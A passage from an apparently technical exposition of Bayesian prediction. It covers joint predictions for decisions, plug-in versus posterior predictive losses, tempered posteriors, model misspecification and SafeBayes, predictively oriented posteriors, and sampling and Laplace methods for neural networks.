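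More data do not necessarily remove this loss. *Information criteria for multistep ahead predictions* (Yano and Komaki, 2015) considers predicting $c$ new labels for every training example. For a well-specified, smooth model with $d$ parameters, as the data set grows, the risk of the posterior predictive approaches $\tfrac d2\log(1+c)$ for any smooth prior, and the risk of the maximum-likelihood plug-in approaches $\tfrac d2 c$. With as many new labels as training examples, these limits are 0.35 and 0.50 nats per parameter. For a single new label, by contrast, the gap shrinks as $1/n^2$, as it did for the normal mean.

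### Decisions and what to observe next

Some decisions depend only on single predictions. For example, a doctor deciding whether to treat one patient needs the probability for that patient. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives examples where single predictions are not enough.

In one example, a service recommends two films and wants the user to enjoy at least one. There are two equally likely types of user. Film A will almost certainly please the first type and displease the second, and film B will do the reverse. Film C has a 73% chance of pleasing the first type and a 50% chance of pleasing the second, and for film D these chances are reversed. Individually, C and D are better, because each has a 62% chance of success, against 50% for A or B. But A and B are the better pair, because nearly every user enjoys one of them, while about 13% of users dislike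 both C and D.

The same paper considers repeated choices. In the simplest version, a player makes 100 flips, choosing between two coins each time, and earns a dollar for each head. One coin is known to be fair. The other has either two heads or two tails, with equal chance. The probability of heads on the next flip is 1/2 for both coins, so someone who has only single-flip predictions has no reason to prefer either. But one flip of the unknown coin shows which kind it is, so a player who starts with that flip and then uses the better coin earns about $75 on average, compared with $50 from flipping only the fair coin. Joint predictions distinguish the coins because two flips of the unknown coin always match.

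Even a forecaster who makes only one prediction at a time needs some joint information to learn. Under a uniform prior, the probability that the next flip is heads is 4/5 both after three heads in three flips and after 79 heads in 98 flips. One more head raises it to 5/6 in the first case but only to 81/101 in the second, so a program that stored only the current probability could not update correctly. Wen and colleagues prove more generally that a forecaster who updates from a stored summary, and stays close to the exact posterior predictive throughout, must keep almost all the information in the past data about the joint distribution of future labels.

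They also show that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, a person who chooses the best action under an approximate joint distribution loses at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ in expected reward, where KL is the divergence from the exact posterior predictive. This bound holds for every decision about those labels, but it is loose. For the plug-in's loss of 0.34 nats on ten labels, the bound is 0.83 out of a possible 1.

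Choosing which label to collect next also requires separating noise from uncertainty about the parameter. In the two-example regression, a label at $x = 6$ would give $\tfrac12\log 7 = 0.97$ nats of information about the weight, and a label at $x = 1$ only 0.08. The plug-in prediction has the same variance at both inputs, so it can't be used to choose between them. Choosing the input with the largest total predictive variance can be a mistake if some labels are noisier than others. If the noise at $x = 1$ had variance 9, that input would have the larger total variance, but its label would give almost no information about the weight.

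Mittal and colleagues compared two kinds of decision rule on simulated data, using transformers (a kind of neural network) that they had trained to predict the next observation in a sequence. One kind used a single simulated observation, and the other simulated a long run of observations and used what the run implied about the parameter. In a game with two uncertain sources of reward, using long runs reduced the reward lost through wrong choices by up to 60%. When the task was to choose which labels to collect, the rules that used long runs reached the same accuracy with nearly ten times fewer labels. Rules that use a single observation do worse because each observation includes noise that more data can't remove. For example, if one option's payments are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other always pays 0, a player who compares single simulated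 payments will choose the worse option 16% of the time, even after learning the averages perfectly.

Wen and colleagues report that Wang and others, also writing in 2021, thought that joint log scores add little in practice to the scores of single labels. How much they add depends partly on the distance between test inputs. If the inputs are far apart, their labels share little uncertainty under many models, so the joint score is close to the sum of the single scores. Under the squared exponential covariance, for example, function values six units apart have a correlation of about one in 66 million. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022) therefore scores many labels at random pairs of inputs. On real data sets, it found that tuned methods performed similarly on single labels but differed significantly on joint predictions.

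*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern on simulated classification problems. Seven ways of training neural networks had average KL losses between 0.122 and 0.130 when predicting single labels, and between 0.95 and 1.38 when predicting ten labels jointly. Performance in a sequential decision task was highly correlated with the joint losses but not significantly correlated with the single-label losses.

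### When the gap closes

For one label at a time and plenty of data, the choice between averaging and plugging in often ceases to matter. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove this for a whole range of predictions. They raise the likelihood to a power $\tau$ before applying Bayes' rule:

$$p_\tau(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\, p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid \theta)^\tau .$$

This is a power posterior, also called a tempered posterior. Setting $\tau = 1$ gives the ordinary posterior. As $\tau$ increases, the posterior contracts around the maximum-likelihood value and its predictions approach the plug-in prediction. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the data lose their influence and the predictions approach those of the prior.

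The theorem has two main assumptions. The predicted distribution must change smoothly with the parameter near $\theta^*$, the value that fits best in the limit of endless data. The power posterior must also concentrate around $\theta^*$, and the estimate used for the plug-in must converge to it. The model need not be well-specified. Write $\varepsilon_n$ for the rate at which the posterior concentrates, $\nu_n$ for the rate at which the estimate converges, and $C$ and $M$ for positive constants ($M$ may depend on $\varepsilon_n$). Then, for all $\tau$ in any fixed interval that excludes zero and infinity, the total variation distance between the tempered and plug-in predictions is at most

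$$2\max\big\{\varepsilon_n + e^{-Cn\tau\varepsilon_n^2/M},\; \nu_n\big\}$$

with a probability that approaches 1. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. In ordinary parametric models both rates are close to $1/\sqrt n$.

They illustrate the theorem with 1,000 simulated data sets from a normal distribution, varying $\tau$ from 0.01 to 100. Over a wide range of $\tau$, the distance from the true distribution hardly changes, because the error in the mean matters much more than the width of the prediction. In the normal model with 100 observations and a flat prior, the ordinary posterior predictive and the plug-in have the same error in the mean. They are 0.0024 apart, while each is typically about 0.03 from the true distribution. With $\tau = 0.1$, the extra width matters about as much as the error in the mean.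 The value of $\tau$ at which the two matter equally falls as $1/\sqrt n$, consistent with the threshold observed in the simulation.

Choosing $\tau$ by cross-validation on small data sets often led to one of the extremes, either the prior's prediction or the plug-in prediction. With larger data sets, many values of $\tau$ predict almost equally well, so there is no clear best value.

McLatchie and colleagues warn against concluding that the plug-in is a safe default, because a small sample may still contain no examples of one label. In their coin simulations, the choice of $\tau$ still mattered for some data sets of 100 flips.

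A prediction can also be close to the truth in total variation distance but have a large expected log loss. Suppose a coin lands tails with probability 0.001. After 100 flips there is a 90% chance that no tail has appeared, in which case the plug-in gives tails probability 0. Its total variation distance from the truth is only 0.001, but its expected log loss is infinite. The posterior predictive under a uniform prior gives tails probability 1/102, which is further from the truth in total variation, but its expected log loss is only 0.007 nats higher than that of the true distribution.

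### Where it stays open

The size of a data set does not by itself show whether the posterior has concentrated enough. A hospital may have data on a million patients, only three of whom have a rare gene variant. If the variant has its own parameter, a prediction for the next such patient is about as uncertain as one based on a data set of three patients.

The number of parameters can also grow with the data. Under a flat prior, a regression with half as many weights as examples has an average $r$ of 1/2 at the training inputs, whether there are 100 examples or a million, so the plug-in's loss stays close to 0.05 nats per label.

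Even with a large sample, the plug-in prediction can also understate the variance at test inputs far from the training data. If the earlier regression is fitted to 1,000 examples, half at input 1 and half at input 2, the posterior precision of the weight is 2,501. The plug-in variance is then almost right at $x^* = 1$, but at $x^* = 50$ it is only about half the posterior predictive variance.

In other cases the data do not identify a parameter at all. Suppose every patient in a study either took both drugs, A and B, or took neither. The label is the sum of the effects of the drugs the patient took plus noise of variance 1, and each drug's effect has an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. Unlimited data from such patients would determine the sum of the two effects but provide no information about their difference. For a new patient who takes only drug A, the predictive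 variance approaches 5.5. A plug-in prediction that splits the total effect evenly has a variance of 1, and its expected log loss is 1.4 nats higher than that of the posterior predictive.

The theorem does not apply to the drug study, because infinitely many parameter values fit equally well and the posterior never concentrates on one. Bayesian neural networks also violate its assumptions, as McLatchie and colleagues acknowledge, so it doesn't settle why sharpened "cold" posteriors sometimes predict better for these networks. Some of the ambiguity between parameter values is harmless, since swapping two hidden units of a network changes its weights but not its predictions. In the drug study, however, the parameter values that fit equally well make different predictions for the new patient, and the spread of those predictions comes entirely from the prior. Only data from patients who take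 one drug without the other could reduce that spread.

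## What happens when no parameter value is true

Aitchison's theorem assumes that some parameter value in the model gives the true distribution of labels. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) argues that this is almost never the case in practice, because people choose their likelihoods partly for convenience. In a model with finitely many parameters, more data make the prior's influence fade, but they cannot add the true distribution to a family that excludes it.

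### Settling on the closest value

Bayes' rule still gives a posterior when the model is misspecified. To see where it ends up, compare two parameter values $\theta$ and $\theta'$. Their posterior odds are

$$\log\frac{p(\theta \mid D)}{p(\theta' \mid D)} = \log\frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta')} + \sum_{i=1}^n \log\frac{p(y_i \mid x_i,\theta)}{p(y_i \mid x_i,\theta')}.$$

Let $p_0$ be the true distribution of labels given inputs, and $p_\theta$ the model's distribution under $\theta$. Each term in the sum has expected value $\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_{\theta'}) - \mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)$, with both divergences averaged over the inputs. If the divergence for $\theta$ is 0.1 nats smaller than for $\theta'$, the log odds in favour of $\theta$ grow by 0.1 per observation on average, even if neither value is true. Under regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates on $\theta^*$, the value with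 the smallest KL divergence from the truth, and the posterior predictive approaches $p_{\theta^*}$.

The parameter value closest to the true distribution in KL divergence, $\theta^*$, can predict most labels badly. For the model $N(\theta, 1)$, a normal distribution with variance 1, $\theta^*$ is the mean of the true distribution. If one label in a thousand is a typing error that reads 1,000 instead of 0, $\theta^*$ moves up by 1, and the model predicts the other 999 badly. As Jewson explains, this sensitivity comes from the log score's unbounded penalty for improbable labels.

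Now suppose the labels come from two groups of equal size, so that the truth is an equal mixture of $N(-2,1)$ and $N(2,1)$, and the forecaster uses the model $N(\theta,1)$. The true mean is 0 and the true variance is 5. The posterior settles at $\theta = 0$, between the groups, and the forecaster ends up predicting $N(0,1)$. That prediction puts 68% of its probability between $-1$ and 1, where only 16% of the labels fall. Its expected log loss is

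$$\tfrac12\log(2\pi) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{E}[y^2] = 0.92 + 2.5 = 3.42 \text{ nats}.$$

A forecaster who knew the true distribution would have an expected loss of 2.05. Averaging the model's predictions at $\theta = -2$ and $\theta = 2$ with equal weight gives the same expected loss, because that average is exactly the true distribution.

Learning can even make the predictions worse. With a prior of $N(0,4)$ on $\theta$, the forecaster's prediction before seeing any data is $N(0,5)$, which happens to have the right mean and variance, and its expected log loss is 2.22. The expected loss rises to 3.49 after one observation, is 3.46 after ten, and then falls slowly towards 3.42. The prior was wide enough to cover both groups, but the data narrowed the distribution over $\theta$ because the model assumes that all the labels share a single value of it.

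The posterior also understates the uncertainty about $\theta^*$ itself. With a flat prior and $n$ observations, its variance is $1/n$, but the average of $n$ labels from the true distribution has variance $5/n$. A 95% posterior interval for $\theta$ therefore contains $\theta^*$ in only about 62% of data sets. Jewson gives the general version of this result, in which the posterior is still approximately normal and centred in the right place, but its spread no longer matches the sampling error of the estimate.

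### Averaging is not combining

A Bayesian average over several models does not necessarily mix them in the proportions that predict best. The machine-learning researcher Thomas Minka makes this point in a short note titled "Bayesian model averaging is not model combination."

The two-group example shows why. Suppose the forecaster allows only two values, $\theta = -2$ and $\theta = 2$, each with prior probability one half. Before any data arrive, the averaged prediction equals the true distribution. But updating compares the hypothesis that every label comes from $N(-2,1)$ with the hypothesis that every label comes from $N(2,1)$. The log posterior odds of the second against the first are $4\sum y_i$, so a single label at 2 makes the second about 3,000 times as probable as the first, and a subsequent label at $-2$ makes them equally probable again. The log odds do not converge as labels accumulate.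 After 100 observations, their standard deviation is 89, and there is about an 88% chance that the posterior favours one value by more than a million to one. Predicting with either value alone gives an expected log loss of 5.42 nats, compared with 2.05 for the equal prior weights.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give a version with coins. The coin is fair, but the model contains only the heads probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, which are equally wrong. Each head in excess of the number of tails multiplies the odds for 0.8 by four, so 55 heads in 100 flips give posterior odds of $4^{10}$, again about a million to one. They connect this with a conjecture about evolutionary trees, where Bayesian methods sometimes give one tree a posterior probability near 1 even though other trees fit about equally badly.

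The arithmetic in these cases is correct. Each posterior weight is the probability that a particular value produced all the data, given that one of the values did. The best proportions for mixing the two predictions are a different unknown. Bayes' rule applies to them too, but only if the model has a parameter for the proportion.

### A regression that goes wrong on easy data

In the two-group example with a continuous $\theta$, the posterior concentrates on the best single value. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) report a linear regression where it fails to do even that at realistic sample sizes.

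In the simulated data, the label is 0.1 times the sum of the first four of 50 standard normal inputs, plus normal noise. The forecaster averages over 51 nested models, which use none of the inputs, the first one, the first two, and so on up to all 50. The priors are standard, with normal priors on the coefficients, an inverse-gamma prior on the noise variance, and a prior over models that favours small ones. In the control experiment the noise variance is 1/40 everywhere, as the models assume.

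In the misspecified experiment, each example depends on a fair coin flip. On heads, all the inputs and the label are exactly 0. On tails, the example is generated as before, but with a noise variance of 1/20, so the average noise variance is still 1/40. The models are wrong because they assume the same noise variance at every input, but they include the true regression line, and the heads examples lie exactly on it. The parameter value with the four correct coefficients and a variance of 1/40 is closest to the truth in KL divergence and gives the smallest expected squared error, and its variance equals that error.

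The Bayesian average did very well on every measure when the models were correct, but when they were wrong, it gave most of its posterior probability to models with far too many inputs. According to Grünwald and van Ommen's longer version, until about 100 observations its squared error was about three times that of the best parameter value, and it overestimated its own accuracy. It eventually recovered, but this took a much larger sample with 100 inputs than with 50. In the control experiment, the extra inputs made almost no difference.

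A variant with polynomials makes the cause easier to see. The true curve is flat at zero, and about half of the 100 examples sit exactly on it at the origin, yet the Bayesian average is a wavy curve. If the forecaster deletes the examples at the origin and trains on the rest, the fit is good.

### Why the log score stays good

These results seem to conflict with the sequential bound, which limits how far the Bayesian's total log loss can exceed that of any parameter value, wherever the labels come from. The best value here has six parameters (an intercept, four coefficients and a variance), so the excess should be about $3\log n$, or 14 nats after 100 observations. For any single parameter value with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the log loss and the squared error also go together:

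$$\text{expected log loss} = \frac{\text{expected squared error}}{2\sigma^2} + \tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

A forecaster with a good total log score should therefore, it seems, have a small squared error.

The formula holds for each parameter value but not for an average over many of them. In linear regression, uncertainty about the coefficients widens the prediction at most inputs but adds almost no width when every input is zero. An average over many elaborate models with little noise can therefore give a very narrow prediction there and wider ones elsewhere. The true noise follows a similar pattern, which no single parameter value can reproduce.

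A rough calculation shows that this can make up for a bad regression line. Suppose the averaged prediction has a variance of 1/400 at the origin and 1/20 elsewhere, and its squared error away from the origin is three times what it should be. Compared with the best parameter value, the averaged prediction gains 1.15 nats on each example at the origin and loses 0.85 on each of the others. The two kinds are equally common, so its average gain is 0.15 nats per example.

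In Grünwald and van Ommen's simulation, the posterior predictive distribution had a better total log score than the best single parameter value for roughly the first 100 observations. After about 90, it led by more than 30 nats. They call this hypercompression, because a lower log loss corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data. If the model and prior were right, a lead of at least $K$ nats over the parameter value that generated the data would have probability at most $e^{-K}$, so a lead of 30 is very strong evidence that the model or prior is wrong.

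The sequential bound thus holds, but it doesn't constrain where the posterior puts its mass, only the averaged prediction, which can be good even when the individual predictions are bad. Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification "bad" if some average over the model is closer to the truth than any single parameter value, and "benign" if no average is. Both examples so far are bad in this sense. With the two groups, the posterior concentrates on the best single value, though a much better average exists. In the regression, by contrast, it produces an average that beats the best single value on log score, but its estimate of the line suffers.

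It is less clear how much this matters outside simulations. Grünwald and van Ommen describe their own design as "evilly chosen", and the effects shrink when the easy examples vary a little instead of coinciding exactly. They cite a master's thesis by Rianne de Heide, who found the same overfitting in daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and in London air-pollution data. Several standard model selection methods, including forms of cross-validation, also did badly on the simulated data, so the problem is not specific to Bayesian methods. The simulations don't prove that the posterior can fail forever, and it does recover when there are finitely many inputs. Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved that permanent failure is possible, but in a more artificial classification problem.

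### A lower learning rate

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is a power posterior with an exponent $\tau$ below 1, which they call the learning rate.

Their explanation of why this works is neat. For a small enough $\tau$, every parameter value satisfies

$$\mathrm{E}\left[\left(\frac{p(y \mid x,\theta)}{p(y \mid x,\theta^*)}\right)^{\tau}\right] \le 1,$$

where the expectation is over the true distribution. One can then build a new model by multiplying the true density by the ratio inside the expectation. The inequality ensures that the result never has a total probability above 1 (any shortfall goes to an extra outcome that never occurs). At $\theta = \theta^*$ the ratio is 1, so this new model contains the truth. Ordinary Bayesian updating in the new model gives exactly the power posterior in the old one, because the true density cancels. The forecaster never needs to know it. Standard theorems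 for well-specified models then apply, and the posterior concentrates on $\theta^*$.

In the two-group example, the inequality holds for every $\theta$ if $\tau$ is at most 1/5. With a flat prior and $\tau = 1/5$, the posterior variance is $5/n$, which matches the sampling variance of the average, and the 95% interval for $\theta^*$ has the right coverage in large samples. The prediction does not improve, however, because the posterior still concentrates at 0 and the expected log loss still approaches 3.42. The large-sample theorem on tempering implies the same for any fixed $\tau$. Letting $\tau$ shrink as data accumulate could keep the posterior wide. But the posterior in this example is always normal, so the prediction is also normal, and no normal prediction can have an expected log loss below 2.22.

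The right $\tau$ depends on the unknown truth, so the forecaster has to learn it. Choosing the $\tau$ whose averaged predictions have the best total log score fails, because that score rewards hypercompression and tends to favour values near 1. Grünwald and van Ommen's algorithm, SafeBayes, goes through the data in order and minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{E}\big[-\log p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)\big],$$

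where $\theta$ comes from the power posterior given the first $i-1$ examples. This is the expected loss of a forecaster who draws one parameter value at random and predicts with it. The sum is small only if most of the posterior mass is on values that predict well by themselves. In the regression experiment the algorithm usually chose a $\tau$ of about 0.4 after 100 observations. It did far better than ordinary Bayes when the models were wrong and only slightly worse when they were right.

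Grünwald and van Ommen's supplementary material describes the limits of this approach. The existing proof that SafeBayes finds a suitable $\tau$ assumes a fixed limit on the ratio between the probabilities that any two parameter values give the same label, and normal noise has no such limit. The proof also applies to an average of the posteriors at all sample sizes so far, not to the final posterior. The chosen $\tau$ depends on the order of the examples even when that order is arbitrary. A lower learning rate also cannot help if the prior puts too little mass near $\theta^*$, or if the best parameter value in KL divergence is not the one the forecaster needs. For example, minimising absolute error requires predicting the median of the labels, but a linear model with normal noise estimates the mean. Jewson adds that a single learning rate cannot in general correct the posterior spread of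 every parameter.

The remedy is also meant specifically to find the best single parameter value. Grünwald and van Ommen recommend ordinary Bayes when only the log score of the predictions matters. That advice makes sense for the regression, where averaging predicted better than any single parameter value for a while. It is much less satisfactory for the two groups, where ordinary Bayes keeps scoring 1.37 nats per observation worse than an average that the same model could provide.

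### Scoring the average

To find that average, one can change what the posterior optimises. Let $Q$ be any distribution over the parameter, and let $p_Q(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid x,\theta)\,dQ(\theta)$ be the prediction that results from averaging over it. The ordinary posterior is the $Q$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \int -\log p(y_i \mid x_i,\theta)\,dQ(\theta) \;+\; \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\text{prior}).$$

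Bayes' rule therefore amounts to a compromise between fitting the data and staying near the prior, and this description makes sense whether or not the model is true. But the first term scores each parameter value separately and then averages the scores. The alternative is to average the predictions first and score the result:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n -\log \int p(y_i \mid x_i,\theta)\,dQ(\theta) \;+\; \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\text{prior}).$$

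The two objectives differ only in the position of the logarithm. As data accumulate, the prior term matters less and the objectives diverge. For the two-group example, the expected values per observation are as follows.

| Distribution $Q$ over $\theta$ | Average of the scores | Score of the average |
|---|---|---|
| All on 0 | 3.42 | 3.42 |
| Normal with mean 0, variance 4 | 5.42 | 2.22 |
| Half on $-2$, half on 2 | 5.42 | 2.05 |

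Spread in $Q$ only worsens the first measure, which is why the ordinary posterior concentrates at a single point. Spread improves the second measure whenever it brings the averaged prediction closer to the truth.

Masegosa reached this conclusion in *Learning under Model Misspecification* (2019) using PAC-Bayes theory, which gives upper bounds on the expected loss of predictions averaged over a distribution $Q$ of parameter values. The usual bound uses Jensen's inequality to replace the loss of the averaged prediction with the average loss of the individual predictions, and the ordinary posterior minimises it. This bound is loose when different parameter values give different predictions. Masegosa used tighter "second-order" bounds that account for these differences to derive another posterior, which predicts better under misspecification. Experiments with Bayesian neural networks illustrated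 the result. Warren Morningstar and colleagues proposed a related method in 2022.

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, turned the idea into a general method. They credit both precursors but note that these covered only the log score and approximated the objective as well as the posterior. Their version works with any proper score, and they call the distribution that minimises its objective the predictively oriented (PrO) posterior. The weight it gives a parameter value reflects the share of the data that this value describes best. The PrO posterior therefore concentrates on a single value if that value describes all the data, as the ordinary posterior would, but stays spread out however much data arrive if different values suit different parts of the data.

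### What the dominance theorem covers

The paper's abstract states that PrO posteriors "predictively dominate" both ordinary and generalised Bayes. The theorem behind this claim assumes independent observations, a score that is convex in the prediction, some regularity of the prior, and that average scores on the data converge to their expected values uniformly over all distributions $Q$. Because the log score is unbounded, it needs extra restrictions to meet the convergence condition. The result holds once the sample is large enough, but the theorem does not give the required size.

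Under these conditions, if some average over the model is closer to the truth than every single parameter value, the PrO posterior has a strictly lower expected divergence from the truth than the posterior that averages the same scores. The gap between it and the best average shrinks to zero at a rate of roughly $\log n/\sqrt n$. If an average can reproduce the truth exactly, as with the two groups, the PrO prediction converges to the truth. McLatchie and colleagues show that its prediction intervals then also have the right coverage in the limit.

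If the model is well-specified, the theorem guarantees only that the PrO posterior is worse by at most a multiple of $\log n/\sqrt n$. This guarantee is weak because, with 10,000 observations, $\log n/\sqrt n$ is about 0.09, while the entire risk of the ordinary posterior predictive in a one-parameter model is about 0.00005 nats. The actual loss may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't rule out a substantial loss. The theorem also weights the sum of scores by about $1/\sqrt n$ in both posteriors, so 10,000 observations count roughly as much as 100 would under Bayes' rule. "Dominance" is therefore narrower here than in Aitchison's result for normal observations.

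### Experiments with PrO posteriors

McLatchie and colleagues' clearest experiment is a classification problem with two inputs, each uniform between $-2$ and 2. The label is always 0 in the top-left quadrant, always 1 in the bottom-right, and a fair coin flip in the other two. No single logistic regression can produce this pattern, but an equal average of two can approximate it arbitrarily well if one switches sharply from 0 to 1 at the vertical axis and the other at the horizontal axis. With 1,000 examples, the ordinary posterior concentrated on a single diagonal boundary and gave overconfident predictions in the coin-flip quadrants. The PrO posterior recovered both boundaries, and its predictions were close to the true probabilities.

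On real data, they used a 21-parameter regression to predict the redshifts of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars from their brightness in several colours. Most of the redshifts are low, with a long tail of high ones. The ordinary posterior's intervals were too narrow at stated levels above 90%, and the PrO posterior had better coverage and a better log score in ten-fold cross-validation. The PrO posterior also predicted house prices better in 506 Boston census tracts, although neighbouring tracts are dependent and the theorem does not cover them. Both comparisons are between two ways of fitting the same model. A regression that allowed skewed errors, fitted by Bayes' rule, might have removed much of the PrO posterior's advantage on the redshifts.

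They also fitted a logistic regression to 5,988 putts by professional golfers, with distance as the input. The PrO posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks, and they suggest that there may be two groups of golfers. The data seem insufficient to show this. Each putt is a single yes-or-no label, so the PrO objective depends on $Q$ only through the average success probability at each distance (and through the prior term). Two groups of golfers could produce the same averages as one group whose success does not follow a logistic curve. The two peaks are good evidence that the logistic curve has the wrong shape, but they don't distinguish between these explanations.

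### The loss of step-by-step updating

Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster can update on one example at a time and discard the old data. The PrO posterior does not allow this. With the log score, it satisfies

$$q(\theta) \propto p(\theta)\,\exp\left\{\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{p(y_i \mid x_i,\theta)}{p_Q(y_i \mid x_i)}\right\},$$

where $q$ is the density of $Q$. The denominator is the averaged prediction for the $i$th label, which depends on all the data. A label counts for more if the current average predicts it poorly. When a new example changes $Q$, it therefore changes the influence of every earlier example, and the forecaster has to keep the data and solve the problem again. The published sampling algorithm, which simulates many interacting parameter values, is also expensive, and McLatchie and colleagues say that simple versions are infeasible for high-dimensional problems.

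The change also affects what the weights mean. In the two-group example, the PrO posterior ends up with half its weight near $-2$ and half near 2. A forecaster who treated these weights as an ordinary posterior and predicted the next two labels jointly would put both in the same group almost every time, although they fall in different groups half the time. The weights describe how often each value applies, so in this example the forecaster should average over the weights separately for each label and multiply the results, which loses the ordinary posterior's main advantage in joint prediction.

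A Bayesian can regard this as a reason to keep the original objective. Jewson explains that its KL term can be justified by coherence, meaning that updating on the data step by step gives the same result as updating all at once. That argument assumes that the forecaster should add up a loss for each parameter value separately. Someone who cares only about the averaged prediction has no obvious reason to accept that assumption.

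### Enlarging the model

Defenders of ordinary Bayes have a more direct reply, which is that the forecaster should have used a better model. If the labels might come from two groups, the model should include that possibility:

$$p(y \mid w,\mu_1,\mu_2) = w\,N(y;\mu_1,1) + (1-w)\,N(y;\mu_2,1).$$

This model has three parameters instead of one and contains the true distribution, so its posterior predictive converges to that distribution. Bayes' rule still applies one label at a time. By the approximation for the sequential bound, the two extra parameters add about $\log n$ nats to the total log loss, or 7 nats after 1,000 observations, while the better predictions reduce it by about 1,370. In the regression example, the natural fix would be a model in which the noise variance can differ between inputs. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in their longer version that anyone who looked at a plot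 of their data would probably have chosen a less misspecified model.

The two sides disagree about how far a better model can solve the problem. Bad misspecification is impossible if the model contains every mixture of its distributions, but for regression with normal noise that would mean allowing arbitrary mixtures of normals at every input, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical. They also note that people successfully use models they know to be wrong, such as logistic regression in spam filters. McLatchie and colleagues object that a mixture model requires priors on the number of components and their weights, and that it has many more parameters, which often lose their individual meaning. The PrO posterior keeps the original parameters and requires only the original prior. Jewson agrees that a better model would remove many of the difficulties, but warns that it may be harder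 to interpret and take longer to compute, and that even very complex models can be misspecified.

José Bernardo and Adrian Smith named the two attitudes in their 1994 textbook. In the M-closed view, the forecaster assumes that one of the models under consideration is true but does not know which. A posterior probability of 0.9 is then the probability that a model is true, and a posterior that settles on one model is working as intended. In the M-open view, the forecaster does not assume that any of the models is true. The 0.9 can't be the probability that the model is true, since the forecaster already believes it is false, so using it as a weight needs another justification, such as the quality of the resulting predictions.

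A forecaster can work as if the list of models were complete, test the predictions, and extend the list when they fail. After each extension, averaging over the model can improve on the expected log score of the closest parameter value by at most $\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_{\theta^*})$, the divergence between the truth and that value. For the single normal, this divergence was 1.37 nats per observation. If the two groups turned out to be slightly skewed, the mixture of two normals would also be misspecified, but the divergence might be only a few hundredths of a nat. The choice between an ordinary and a predictively oriented posterior would then make little difference to the log score.

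## Computing the posterior predictive for neural networks

The exact predictive formula for linear regression relies on a log posterior density that is quadratic in the weights. Neural networks lack this property because they pass weighted sums of their inputs through nonlinear functions, usually in many layers. One of the smallest examples has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and predicts $b\tanh(ax)$ plus noise of variance 1. With standard normal priors, its posterior is

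$$p(a,b \mid D) \propto \exp\Big\{-\tfrac12(a^2+b^2) - \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^n \big(y_i - b\tanh(a x_i)\big)^2\Big\}.$$

Because $a$ is inside the tanh, no standard integral applies. With two weights, a computer can approximate the integral by summing the density over a grid of values. With 100 weights and ten values for each, the grid would have $10^{100}$ points, and even a small image classifier has hundreds of thousands of weights.

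The posterior also has many peaks. Reversing the signs of both $a$ and $b$ leaves every prediction unchanged, so each peak has a mirror image. In a network with ten such units in one layer, reversing signs and reordering units gives about 3.7 billion equivalent versions of a typical parameter value. Missing these copies doesn't change the prediction. But other peaks correspond to networks that fit the training data about equally well and make different predictions for new inputs, so missing those peaks does change it.

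### Sampling parameter values

The most direct approach is to draw $S$ parameter values $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_S$ from the posterior and average their predictions:

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) \approx \frac1S\sum_{s=1}^S p(y^* \mid x^*, \theta_s).$$

This works well with few draws, but getting them is the hard part. For the coin with three heads in three flips and a uniform prior, 27 independent draws estimate the probability of tails as 0.20, with a standard error of about 0.03.

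Markov chain Monte Carlo methods move through the parameter space so that the long-run share of time spent in each region equals its posterior probability. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a landscape whose height is the negative log posterior. In each round, the algorithm gives the particle a random push and follows its motion in many small steps, using the gradient of the log posterior. It then accepts or rejects the end point with a probability that corrects for the error in the steps. HMC would sample the exact posterior if it ran forever, but a finite run may never reach an important region, and this may not be evident from the output. Each small step also requires a pass through all the training data.

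Stochastic-gradient Monte Carlo needs less computation because it estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples and skips the accept-or-reject step. It closely resembles stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train a network, with extra noise added. Both shortcuts introduce error. Suppose the posterior for a single weight is a standard normal and each step replaces $\theta$ with $\theta - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\theta + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,z$, where $z$ is fresh standard normal noise. The samples then have variance $1/(1-\varepsilon/4)$, which is 1.33 instead of 1 for a step size of $\varepsilon = 1$. Noise from the batches increases the variance further. Smaller steps reduce both errors, but the chain then takes longer to explore the posterior.

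### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation, which MacKay used for classification networks in 1992, approximates the posterior over a network's weights with a Gaussian centred on the MAP estimate found by training. Its covariance is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at that estimate. For a million weights this matrix has a trillion entries, so people usually keep only its diagonal or some of its blocks.

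The Laplace approximation leaves out all peaks but one and treats the posterior around that peak as Gaussian. The coin example shows how the Gaussian assumption can make predictions inaccurate. After three heads, the posterior for $\theta$ peaks at the edge, where the approximation does not apply. The posterior for the log odds has a proper peak at $\log 4$, and the Laplace approximation there has variance 1.25. The true posterior is skewed, with mean 1.83 and variance 1.93. Averaging over the approximation gives heads a probability of about 0.75, compared with the correct 0.80. Plugging in the peak alone describes the posterior much less well than the Gaussian does, but it gives exactly 0.80 because its two errors (a centre that is too low and no spread) happen to cancel.

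### Variational inference

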